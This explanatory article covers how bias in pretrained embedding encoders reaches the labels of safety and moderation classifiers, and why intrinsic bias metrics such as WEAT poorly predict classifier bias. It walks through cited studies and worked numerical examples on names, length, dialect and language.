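# How bias in pretrained embedding models reaches safety labels and benchmark analyses

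## What is an embedding model, and where do safety systems use one?

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a text or an image. The program that produces it, called an embedding model or encoder, has learned from large amounts of data to give similar items similar lists. Search engines and recommendation systems use embeddings to find related items quickly. Many systems that screen social media posts, or the prompts and answers of chatbots, also turn each item into an embedding and derive a safety label from it, such as "toxic", "hateful" or "unsafe". Developers usually build these systems with an existing pretrained encoder instead of training their own. If that encoder links a group, a name or a language to harm, the safety labels can reflect the same mistake.

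### From words to vectors

Mathematicians call a list of numbers a vector and picture it as an arrow. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly the two arrows point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers at matching positions in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. For example, an encoder that used only two numbers per text might give "I will hurt you" the vector (3, 4), "I am going to injure you" the vector (4, 3) and "The soup needs salt" the vector (4, −3). Each arrow has length 5. The two threats score (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. The first threat and the soup sentence score (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0, so their arrows are at right angles. Real encoders use far longer lists (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large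 produces 3,072 numbers per text), and a single position rarely has a meaning that a person could identify.

The first widely used embeddings covered single words. Google released word2vec in 2013, Stanford University followed with GloVe, and fastText added a way to build a word's vector partly from the letter sequences inside it. All three learn similar vectors for words that appear in similar contexts. Prejudice can enter the same way. If a collection of news text mentions a group mainly in crime reports, the vector for that group's name moves closer to the vectors for crime words, even though nobody labelled anything as criminal. These vectors are also static, so "club" has the same vector whether the text is about a sandwich, a building or a weapon.

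Later models such as BERT compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, based on the sentence around it. Sentence encoders such as Sentence-BERT compress a whole sentence or passage into one vector, which most safety applications need. Commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere also do this, as do open models such as Qwen3-Embedding.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also compute a vector for every word fragment at every layer. These vectors, called hidden states, can serve as embeddings without a separate encoder. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reports that small classifiers trained on the hidden states of an unchanged language model matched or nearly matched specialised moderation models on two safety datasets.

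Image-text encoders place pictures and sentences in one shared space, where they can be compared directly. CLIP, the best-known, learned from captioned images to place each image near its own caption. Moderation research already uses newer encoders of this type. For each new post on the social network Bluesky, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B to find the ten most similar posts under every moderation label, which then serve as examples for judging the new post.

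### Four uses in safety work

The design that takes the least computing to train leaves the encoder unchanged (a frozen encoder) and trains only a small model, the classifier head, on top of it. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation system of this kind that the Singapore Government runs for its own text services. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large embeds each text, and a head with only 0.85 million parameters then outputs a safe/unsafe verdict and scores for six categories of harm. The training set held only 26,207 texts, and the team can retrain the head in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. This suits an agency that needs a filter for Singlish, the local mix of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, but has no budget for training a large model. However, the head can use only the information in the embedding. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) reports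 its best results on sorting Arabic prompts into safe and unsafe with the same design, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3 and logistic regression, one of the simplest possible heads, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding into a probability.

Developers can instead keep training the encoder itself on safety labels, which is called fine-tuning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) fine-tunes ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters, to produce LeanGuard. LeanGuard is a guardrail model, meaning it screens the inputs or outputs of an AI system. Three small classifiers, called heads, use the same embedding to predict whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response refuses or complies. Training on 127,465 labelled conversations adjusted every weight in the encoder. LeanGuard's average F1 on public benchmarks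 was 82.9 out of 100, where F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught. A guardrail three times its size that writes out its reasoning before classifying scored 82.05.

Most guardrail models are larger still, as Na points out. They are language models with billions of parameters, fine-tuned to write their verdicts as text. Meta's Llama Guard established this design. These models have no separate embedding step, but their verdicts still depend on representations from pretraining. Fine-tuning makes it harder to trace where a bias came from, because training on the labels also changes the embeddings. An association from pretraining may fade, persist or grow stronger.

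A system can also compare new items with known harmful ones instead of using a trained classifier. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok does this for harmful video trends that appear too suddenly for anyone to collect a training set. Moderators or an algorithm pick a few "seed" videos from the trend. The system embeds the seeds and each new upload, and uses the upload's highest cosine similarity to any seed as its risk score. When the score exceeds preset thresholds, the system flags the video for review, restricts it or escalates the case. TikTok started with CLIP's image model and the text encoder RoBERTa, then trained them further on 430 million videos. In a manual check of three live trends, the similarity search caught more than 95% of the offending videos, while the platform's ordinary classifier caught less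 than 3%. Much of that gap is probably due to the search having examples of each trend. *Case as Judge* (2026) extends the idea to general moderation, replacing the classifier with a vote among stored cases.

The same technique can be used to find unsafe examples in a language model's training data, with less encouraging results. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 short biographies labeled with the person's occupation and added 150 biographies of female physicians whose label they had changed to "nurse". They embedded all the examples with a commercial OpenAI model, ranked them by similarity to the average embedding of a small validation set, and removed the top 100, whereas TikTok uses a fixed score as its cutoff. Half of the 100 were corrupted examples, compared with the 1.5% expected from a random draw.

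Removing the examples that embedding search flagged did not reliably help, however. Pan and colleagues measured the gender gap as the share of male physicians whom the retrained model recognised as physicians, minus the share of female ones. After the clean-up, the gap fell from 0.08 to 0.04 for one language model, Gemma-2-9B, but rose from 0.16 to 0.28 for another, Llama-3-8B. They suspect that the search selected examples by subject matter and removed sound ones along with the corrupted ones. The result shows that a filter can find many bad examples and still leave the model worse. It is more a warning than a measured failure rate, because it comes from a single task in which embedding search was the baseline for a rival method.

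Clustering gives an overview of a collection too large to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models. A language model first summarises each conversation, and an encoder embeds the summary. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns every embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Finally, Claude reads a sample from each group and writes a title for the group. On almost 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues still list the encoder as one of Clio's weak points, because it can group conversations badly when they fit no single category or concern a rare topic.

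Researchers have applied this method directly to harmful content. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) clusters harmful chatbot responses to describe how chatbots fail people in crisis, and other researchers use the method to map what safety benchmarks cover. However, a fluent cluster title can hide a poor grouping. In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) object that the embedding step is opaque and loses information contained in the summaries. They add that the standard scores for cluster quality use the same embeddings that produced the clusters, so the clusters can be expected to score well even if they are useless. This circularity is a real problem, although Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues are also promoting a competing method.

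### What counts as bias

Bias here means systematic error tied to a feature that should not affect the label. A filter that makes mistakes at random is inaccurate but not biased, while one whose mistakes fall mainly on posts in one dialect is biased even if its overall accuracy is high. Which features should matter depends on the label. The language of a threat has no bearing on whether it is a threat, but the group a sentence names may well affect whether it is hateful.

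Most fairness research deals with social bias, which concerns features such as gender, race, religion or sexual orientation. Embeddings can also react to features that have no obvious connection to a social group. *What is in a name?* (2025) compares a short story with a retelling under different character names, and with a different story that keeps the original name. Text-embedding-3-large, the encoder in the Singapore system, gave the retelling a similarity to the original of 0.741 and the different story 0.808, so the shared name outweighed the shared plot. Text length and language can distort similarity in the same way. For example, a long harmless complaint could land closer to long threats than to a short harmless complaint. Social bias and these other effects overlap in practice, because names hint at ethnicity and a filter that works badly in Tamil works badly for Tamil speakers.

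Two error rates measure such differences. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a system labels harmful, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it labels harmless. Suppose the filter checks 900 harmless posts and 100 harmful ones. If it flags 45 of the harmless posts and misses 20 of the harmful ones, its false positive rate is 45/900 = 5% and its false negative rate is 20/100 = 20%. Suppose also that 100 of the harmless posts are in a minority dialect, and that 13 of the 45 wrong flags fall on them. The false positive rate is then 13/100 = 13% for writers of that dialect and 32/800 = 4% for everyone else, a difference that the overall rate of 5% does not show.

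False positives harm the person who wrote the text, who loses a post or gets no answer from a chatbot. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Author bias occurs when a filter wrongly flags harmless posts by members of one group more often than those by others. False negatives harm whoever the content targets or endangers. The same classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation of it. Target bias occurs when a filter misses hateful posts aimed at one group more often than those aimed at others. A stricter threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so a system can show either bias against a group, or both.

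### Where a bias can enter

Encoder-derived bias is the part of a classifier's bias that comes from its encoder. Tan and colleagues trained the same head on the same texts with several encoders, so only the encoder differed. On harmful content in Tamil, the version with OpenAI's encoder reached an F1 of 66.6, while the version with Cohere's embed-v4.0 reached 3.8, though it scored 61.1 on Singlish. The training texts contained hardly any Tamil, however, so the head depended entirely on the encoder to carry over what the head had learned from other languages. Better Tamil data might have narrowed the gap.

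Labelled data can introduce bias, called data-derived bias, no matter how good the encoder is. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, 150 altered biographies raised the gender gap of Llama-3-8B from 0.04 to 0.16. In ordinary moderation data, such errors are unintentional. Annotators may read a dialect as aggressive, or a group may appear mostly as the target of abuse, so the classifier learns to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse.

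The test set distorts what people believe about the classifier's behaviour without changing the behaviour itself. Two of the English benchmarks on which Tan and colleagues evaluated their system, SORRY-Bench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only unsafe prompts, so they cannot reveal false positives against any group. A filter that flagged every sentence would get a perfect score on both. The reference labels may also be wrong. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's concern scores as the truth when they looked for errors in Anthropic's classifiers. This comparison misses any mistake that Claude and the classifiers share.

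## How does a bias in the embedding become a wrong safety label?

A frozen encoder with a linear head is the easiest system in which to follow an error from the embedding to the label. The head multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant. With z for the embedding, w for the list of weights and b for the constant, the score is

s = w · z + b

The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns the score s into a probability that the text is harmful. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags every text that scores above 0.

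### What an identity swap does to the score

An identity swap changes only the group that a sentence names. If the original sentence has the embedding z and the changed sentence has z + d, then d is the shift that the swap causes, and the new score is

w · (z + d) + b = (w · z + b) + w · d

The swap changes the score by exactly w · d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmless sentence scores −1.0. Its probability is 0.27, so the filter lets it pass. If the swap adds 1.4, the score becomes 0.4 and the probability 0.60, so the filter flags the sentence even though it is still harmless.

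The effect of a swap on the score depends on the direction of d as well as its length, because w · d equals the length of w times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them. A small movement along w can change the label, even though a much larger one at right angles to w would leave the score unchanged. Two versions of a text can therefore have very similar embeddings and still get different labels.

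Whether the label changes also depends on the starting score. The same shift of 1.4 raises the probability for a sentence that scores −5 from 0.7% to 2.7%, so it still passes. Only harmless texts that score between −1.4 and 0 become false positives. If 3% of harmless texts lie in that band, the swap adds three percentage points to the false positive rate. The texts most at risk are probably those that already resemble abuse, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it.

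The same association can also make the filter both flag harmless mentions of the second group and miss attacks on the first. Swapping the group names back subtracts 1.4 from the score, so a harmful text that scores 0.4 when it names the second group scores −1.0 when it names the first.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN'T BELIEVE IT'S NOT ROBUST*, apply the same algebra to toxicity heads on frozen language-model embeddings, but the shift they add is artificial noise. Random noise raises some scores and lowers others, so it makes the filter less accurate without affecting one group in particular. An identity swap is more worrying because it can shift the scores of many sentences in the same direction.

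Real systems are more complicated than this derivation. Modern encoders take context into account, so d differs from sentence to sentence. A head with hidden layers also has no single w. For small shifts, the gradient of the score (how fast the score changes as each number in the embedding changes) replaces w, and it also varies with the text. The same swap may therefore change one sentence's label but not another's, so an auditor needs many sentences to estimate the average effect.

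### Two sources of the same error

Either the encoder or the labelled data can make w · d large. The table shows four invented cases for an encoder that produces only two numbers per text, one for hostility and one for whether the text mentions a certain group. Here d is the shift in those two numbers from adding a neutral mention of the group.

| Encoder | Training texts for the head | d | w | w · d |
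|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places the group near hostility | Never mention the group | (0.7, 1) | (2, 0) | 1.4 |
| Keeps the group separate | Mention it mostly in abuse | (0, 1) | (2, 1.4) | 1.4 |
| Keeps the group separate | Mention it equally in harmless and abusive texts | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Places the group near hostility | Mention it equally in harmless and abusive texts | (0.7, 1) | (2, −1.4) | 0 |

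The top row shows encoder-derived bias. The head has correctly learned to treat only hostility as harmful, but the encoder adds some hostility to the embedding whenever a sentence mentions the group. The second row shows data-derived bias. The encoder is unbiased here, but the head has learned from skewed labels to treat a mention of the group as a sign of harm. Both filters make the same mistake on the same sentence, so the wrong label alone is not enough to identify the cause. In the last row, the head has learned from harmless examples to subtract the hostility that the encoder wrongly added. Labelled data can therefore correct an encoder's bias as well as create a new one, at least when the embedding carries enough information to distinguish the group from hostility.

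The first row also explains how to isolate the encoder's contribution. Developers usually train a linear head with a penalty on large weights. The best weights under such a penalty are a weighted sum of the training embeddings:

w = Σ αᵢ zᵢ

Here αᵢ is positive for harmful training texts and negative for harmless ones, and its size grows with the head's error on that text. Substituting this into the shift gives

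w · d = Σ αᵢ (zᵢ · d)

The shift is large and positive when d points more towards the harmful training texts than towards the harmless ones. If no training text mentions the group, the head cannot have learned about it directly from the labels, so the overlap between d and the harmful texts must come from how the encoder arranges its vectors. This conclusion holds only if the training texts also contain no name, neighbourhood or dialect that stands in for the group.

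In 2019, Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, built a test on this idea. They trained a logistic head on the vectors of positive and negative opinion words, assuming that the labels of those words carried no bias about groups. They then applied the head to words for nationalities and religions and recorded the probability that each was negative. Scaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives each of the t words a share Pᵢ, and the bias score measures how far the shares are from equal:

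RNSB = Σ Pᵢ log(t Pᵢ)

A relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB) score of 0 means that every group gets the same share of negative sentiment. For nationalities, GloVe scored 0.62, word2vec 0.19 and the ConceptNet embeddings 0.01. For religions, the scores were 0.37, 0.10 and 0.03, respectively. The opinion words and the type of classifier head stayed the same, so the embeddings account for the differences.

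The 2017 ConceptNet tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying* comes even closer to measuring w · d for whole sentences. It trains a linear head on frozen GloVe vectors for opinion words, then scores each sentence by averaging its word scores, with higher scores meaning more positive. The head classified 95% of unseen opinion words correctly. But changing one neutral word in "Let's go get Italian food", from "Italian" to "Mexican", lowered the score by 1.65, from 2.04 to 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, while "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47. Across 153 first names, the ethnic group associated with a name accounted for about 21% of the variation in scores.

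Adding 800 neutral words to the tutorial's training data gave much the same result. Extra neutral examples evidently do not help much when they give the head no information about the names. ConceptNet has an interest in the comparison because it publishes rival embeddings, but Sweeney and Najafian independently reached a similar ranking.

These experiments provide good evidence that an encoder alone can bias a classifier, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect in a safety filter. Both experiments use static word vectors and predict sentiment, and a head trained to detect threats would have different weights. "Negative" is also a much broader category than "harmful", since it includes words such as "funeral" that aren't harmful.

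### Why an encoder need not be prejudiced to cause trouble

Data-derived bias also depends on the encoder, because a head can react to mentions of a group only if the embedding records them. The embedding doesn't have to represent the group negatively. In the second row of the table, the encoder records only that the text mentions the group, and the head learns the bias from the skewed labels. In the sum above, zᵢ · d is large for abusive training texts that mention the group, because their embeddings contain something close to d.

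Current language models keep traces of dialect in their hidden states. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) trained logistic regression to recognise whether a reasoning problem was written in Standard American English or African American English from a model's hidden state just before its answer. Accuracy was at least 99% for all nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, where guessing would give 50%. It stayed above 86% even when Yang forced the models to read the text character by character instead of in their usual word fragments. A linear safety head on similar hidden states could therefore respond to dialect if dialect helped predict its training labels, though Yang's experiment does not show that any safety head does so.

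The encoder also influences which clues the head relies on most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes classifiers trained on the representations of a small neural network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Both linear and nonlinear classifiers relied much more on the easy feature when both features predicted the label well, but the classifiers used the two about equally when neither did. If a group's name is easier to read from an embedding than a sentence's intent, a head trained on skewed labels may likewise rely more on the name. The distinction between bias from the encoder and bias from the data would then be useful but inexact, because the skew comes from the labels but the encoder determines how readily the head learns it.

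Discarding all information about groups would prevent data-derived bias, but a hate-speech filter needs some of that information. Whether "They should all be deported" is hate speech depends on whether "they" are an ethnic minority or convicted spies. The filter should therefore judge the mention of a group and the hostility together. A linear head can only add a fixed amount to the score for each, unless the encoder already represents their combination.

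*Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models* (Anoop K, Gangan and colleagues, 2022) divides the process more finely, into bias in the pretraining text, bias that the learning procedure adds, and bias in the data and labels for the final task. A developer who buys or downloads a finished encoder gets the first two together, so the coarser division is usually enough.

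### Systems that compare instead of classify

A system that compares new items with stored harmful examples has no trained head, but an almost identical sum applies. If all embeddings have length 1, the cosine similarity between a text z and a stored example e is simply z · e. After a swap it becomes

(z + d) · e = z · e + d · e

The stored example now takes the place of w. In another invented case, a harmless post has a similarity of 0.76 to a stored threat, and the system flags anything at or above 0.80. If changing the group mentioned in the post adds 0.07, the similarity rises to 0.83 and the system flags it.

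Bias can still come from the encoder or from the stored examples. The encoder may place the group near threats in general, so that d · e is positive even for a threat that names nobody. Or the moderators may have stored only threats that mention the group, so that any post about the group has something in common with the collection. This second problem can grow with the collection, because under a rule like TikTok's, which uses the highest similarity to any stored example, adding examples can raise a text's score but never lower it. One badly chosen example is enough to flag a harmless post. But moderators can see which example caused the flag and delete it, which is much simpler than correcting learned weights.

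### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes both the encoder and the head, so d and w both change. Training on harmless texts that mention the group pushes the encoder to separate the group from hostility. In the two-number example, this might reduce the group's shift on the hostility position from 0.7 to 0.1, which lowers w · d from 1.4 to 0.2 if the head stays at (2, 0). But fine-tuning can also magnify differences on the hostility position, because that makes harmful texts easier to detect. If those differences grow by half and no training example corrects the group's shift, the shift grows from 0.7 to 1.05 and w · d from 1.4 to 2.1. Skewed labels can also create an association that the original encoder did not have.

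Studies of image models disagree on whether pretrained bias survives fine-tuning. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that it tends to, sometimes even when the new training data do not contain the bias. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that bias probably persisted in earlier work because the researchers had frozen some layers. It also cites language research in which the fine-tuning data affected bias more than the pretraining data did. If freezing is the explanation, the risk depends largely on how much of the encoder a developer freezes, and it is highest when the whole encoder is frozen.

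*From Global to Local* (2025) goes further, arguing that different CLIP models converge to the same representation when developers adapt them to the same language model, which makes their original biases "largely irrelevant" to later tasks. This argument doesn't cover a filter that uses CLIP embeddings without that adaptation. None of the three works measures safety labels.

### Names

The algebra also holds when d represents something other than a social group. Any feature that shifts an embedding can shift the label, and names shift embeddings a good deal. Like text-embedding-3-large, 13 of the 14 embedding models in *What is in a name?* gave a shared name more weight than a shared plot. The gap was widest for multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1, with 0.907 for the shared name and 0.579 for the shared plot. The exception was Google's Gemini embedding model, with 0.848 for the name and 0.864 for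 the plot.

In a larger test, the researchers made 20 versions of each film summary with randomly chosen names of people and countries, then compared every version with every other. If names had no influence, the average similarity would be 1. It ranged from 0.68 for msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5 to 0.89 for Gemini, with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large at 0.78. Some of that difference is legitimate, since a film set in France differs from one set in Belgium, but the effect persisted when the researchers changed only the names of people.

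*What is in a name?* tests anonymisation as a remedy, using a language model to delete the names of people, places and organisations before the encoder embeds the text. The test used ten sets of three paragraphs: an original, a paraphrase with different names and an unrelated text with the same names. The measure was AUC, the probability that a matching pair gets a higher similarity than a non-matching one. Chance would give 0.5. Anonymisation raised text-embedding-3-large's AUC from 0.21 to 1.0. Thirteen of the 14 models began below 0.5, and all 14 reached at least 0.94.

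Ten hand-built sets designed to expose the problem are weak evidence of its size in ordinary text. For a better idea, the researchers took 1,600 machine-written summaries that people had rated for relevance and checked how well each summary's similarity to human-written summaries matched those ratings. Anonymisation raised the rank correlation from 0.245 to about 0.33 for all-distilroberta-v1, but only from 0.366 to 0.382 for text-embedding-3-large. For voyage-3-lite it fell from 0.359 to 0.322. The stronger models evidently had less to gain from anonymisation, and voyage-3-lite evidently lost useful information.

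Anonymisation would also have drawbacks in moderation. Deleting names can hide that a threat targets a real person or that an insult targets people from a particular country. Anonymisation also requires a call to a language model for every text, which removes much of the compute saving from using an embedding filter. It might suit a first comparison with stored examples, if the final decision uses the original text.

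ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* discusses an older case in which names affected a safety label, something *What is in a name?* does not test. In 2017, Perspective API, Google's service for scoring the toxicity of comments, gave higher scores to text containing names such as "DeShawn". The Perspective team denied that the model was biased against non-white names and blamed the way the system handled words outside its vocabulary. Those words included "DeShawn" but none of the typical names of white Americans.

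Even if the team's account is correct, the filter treated people differently because of how it represented their names. The repair would be different, though, because a larger vocabulary might fix a problem with unknown words but would not remove a learned association between a name and abuse. Modern encoders split unfamiliar names into fragments, so the unknown-word problem is less likely today.

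### Length and position

Long texts can look alike simply because they are long. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive this for encoders that average the vectors of all the word fragments in a text. In many models, those vectors share a common direction, μ, whatever the text is about. Each fragment adds its own variation around μ. Averaging cancels much of the variation and leaves μ intact, so longer texts end up closer to μ and hence to one another. For two unrelated texts with m and n fragments, the expected similarity is approximately

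1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is the strength of the individual variation relative to the common direction. Mitra and Kumar checked the formula on random vectors, which contain no meaning at all. With their settings ρ is about 41, so the formula gives 0.20 for two texts of 10 fragments and 0.71 for two texts of 100.

The effect of text length on similarity varies widely between encoders. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured the average similarity between comments. As length increased from 10 words to 150, average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, an encoder trained to compare sentences. With all-mpnet-base-v2, which was also trained to compare sentences, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. *An Automated Length-Aware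 Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) likewise found that length did not correlate strongly enough with the values in its encoder's embeddings to change similarity materially. Each encoder therefore needs its own check for length bias.

Where a length bias exists, it could affect safety labels. BGE's increase of 0.16 is more than twice the 0.07 that changed the label in the similarity example above. A fixed cut-off would then be stricter for long posts than for short ones. A trained head might also learn to use length as a clue if most of the abuse in its training data is short. None of these works tests either possibility. Liu and Shu studied whether online discussions had become more uniform, and Mitra and Kumar studied how models represent programming languages and translations.

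A sentence's position in a text also affects the embedding. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents or removed parts of them. Changes at the start reduced similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. A threat at the end of a long, friendly message might therefore affect the embedding less than the same threat at the beginning. Lee and colleagues did not test this on a safety filter, but an auditor could by placing the same harmful sentence at different points in a message.

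### Dialect and language

Differences in dialect shift embeddings only slightly, but the direction of the shift is a concern. Yang used EmbeddingGemma, a current text encoder from Google, to compare tweets in African American English with rewrites in Standard American English. The average similarity was 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts, so the encoder represents the two versions as close in meaning. However, random typing errors in 5% of characters changed the embedding less, with similarities of about 0.95.

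A similarity of 0.92 between vectors of length 1 corresponds to a distance of 0.4, more than a third of the distance between unrelated texts. If a head's weight vector had a length of, say, 5, the change of dialect could move the score by anything from −2 to 2. We can't tell from the similarity alone where in that range the shift falls.

Some current systems label a post differently depending on its dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares the sentiment that six language models assign to posts in African American English and Standard American English. Translation can alter a post's meaning, so the researchers kept only posts that received the same label in two African American English versions. Depending on the model, between 13% and 48% of these posts received a different label in Standard American English. This makes dialect errors in safety labels plausible,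 but the study tested only sentiment labels and did not separate the effect of the models' internal representations from that of their later training, so it does not trace any safety error to an encoder.

Multilingual encoders often rate two texts in the same language as too similar. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used multilingual-e5-large to search a collection of passages that existed in ten languages. A Chinese question had ten correct results, one in each language, but on average about 17 of the top 20 results were Chinese passages on the wrong subject, and fewer than one was a wrong passage in another language. Removing part of the language signal from the embeddings reduced the wrong Chinese passages to about 5 and raised the share of correct passages found from 26% to 68%. The preference for same-language text varies between encoders. *What Drives Cross-lingual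 Ranking?* (2025) also found it strong in multilingual-E5, while a Nomic encoder was the most balanced of those it tested.

These experiments tested search, but the same bias could cause errors in moderation. If a system stores its examples of threats in English, a Chinese threat may fall below the similarity cut-off because of its language. If the stored Chinese examples are mostly harmful, the system could instead flag harmless Chinese posts.

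Language also has the clearest link from the encoder to an actual safety label. The Singapore filter's performance on Tamil text collapsed when only the encoder was changed, and none of the work on names, length or dialect makes such a controlled comparison for a safety label. This does not prove that a same-language preference was responsible, because the weaker encoder may simply represent Tamil poorly.

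## Does bias measured in an embedding predict bias in the classifier?

Tan and colleagues found the Tamil failure only by training complete filters and running them on labelled text. A developer choosing between encoders would rather find such problems before building a filter. An intrinsic metric is meant to make this possible by measuring bias in the embeddings, usually using only a few lists of words. An extrinsic metric measures bias in the finished classifier's errors, for example as the difference between two groups' false positive rates. It requires a trained classifier and test texts labelled for both harm and group, which are scarce.

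If intrinsic scores predicted extrinsic ones, developers could reject biased encoders in minutes. For hate speech, most of the evidence suggests that they can't.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people pair, for example, flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapted the test to word vectors, replacing reaction time with cosine similarity. The resulting Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) became the most common intrinsic metric of embedding bias.

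WEAT needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives an example in which X holds words such as "algebra", Y words such as "poetry", A male words and B female words. For a safety filter, X and Y might be names from two ethnic groups, with unpleasant words in A and pleasant ones in B. Each target word x gets the score

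s(x, A, B) = mean of cos(x, a) over A − mean of cos(x, b) over B

and the effect size compares the two target lists:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one name in X has similarities of 0.30 and 0.26 to two unpleasant words, and 0.20 and 0.16 to two pleasant words. Its score is the difference between the two averages, 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10. If the other name in X scores 0.06 and the two names in Y score 0.02 and −0.02, the mean score is 0.08 for X and 0 for Y. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.0516, so the effect size is (0.08 − 0) / 0.0516 = 1.55. Psychologists conventionally call an effect size above 0.8 large. For flowers and insects, WEAT gave an effect size of 1.50, close to the 1.35 that psychologists measured in 32 people.

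A permutation test then checks whether the difference could be due to chance. It divides the same target words into two equal lists in other ways and counts how often the difference is larger than the original. Four words allow only six divisions, so a real test needs longer lists.

If all vectors have length 1, WEAT's s(x, A, B) equals x · g, where g is the average of the unpleasant vectors minus the average of the pleasant ones. The numerator of WEAT's effect size is therefore d · g, where d is the difference between the average vectors of the two groups' names. In a linear filter with weight vector w, the two groups' average logits differ by w · d. WEAT can therefore predict the filter's errors only to the extent that g, which comes from the word lists, points in the same direction as w, which comes from the training labels.

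The effect size also doesn't measure the absolute size of the difference. If all four scores in the example were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would be too, so the effect size would still be 1.55. But if d were ten times smaller, the filter's score would shift only a tenth as much, perhaps too little to change any label.

WEAT has other known weaknesses. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) adds that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists but cannot prove that there are no stereotypes. A low score might mean the researcher chose the wrong words.

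### Making embeddings more and less biased

Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that word vectors contain human-like associations. Other researchers later used it to judge whether debiasing had made an embedding fairer, assuming that any classifier built on the embedding would become fairer too. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no earlier work that confirmed this assumption, so they tested it on hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

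They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, then made versions with more and less bias in two ways. First, they changed the training text. Deleting sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", reduced the bias, and deleting sentences that contradicted one increased it. Second, they moved the finished vectors with an algorithm called Attract-Repel, which could push "she" away from "housekeeper" and pull it towards "analyst", or do the reverse. For each version, they measured the WEAT effect size, froze the embedding, trained a classifier on it and measured how differently the classifier treated two groups.

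They measured that difference in precision and in recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the filter flags, or 1 minus the false negative rate.

One task was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. Its test set, WinoBias, contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and versions where the pronoun contradicts the stereotype. A biased system does better on the stereotypical versions. The other was hate speech detection, in English and Spanish. For English, the team labelled 10,000 test tweets by whether they targeted men, women or neither. The Spanish data covered hate against women and against migrants.

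Spanish also required new word lists. In the existing translation of WEAT, almost all the nouns for science and for art were grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so bias scores from the old lists would have reflected grammar as well as prejudice.

If WEAT were a dependable guide, every combination of task, algorithm and metric would have shown a clear positive correlation. None of the tasks did so throughout:

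| Task | Correlation between WEAT and the gap between groups |
|---|---|
| Coreference, English | Moderate and positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
| Hate speech, English | None overall. For recall, positive when the team moved the vectors and negative when it changed the training text |
| Hate speech against women, Spanish | No positive correlation, and a negative one for precision with fastText |
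| Hate speech against migrants, Spanish | None overall. One positive result in a subset of the data, which the team thinks is probably noise |

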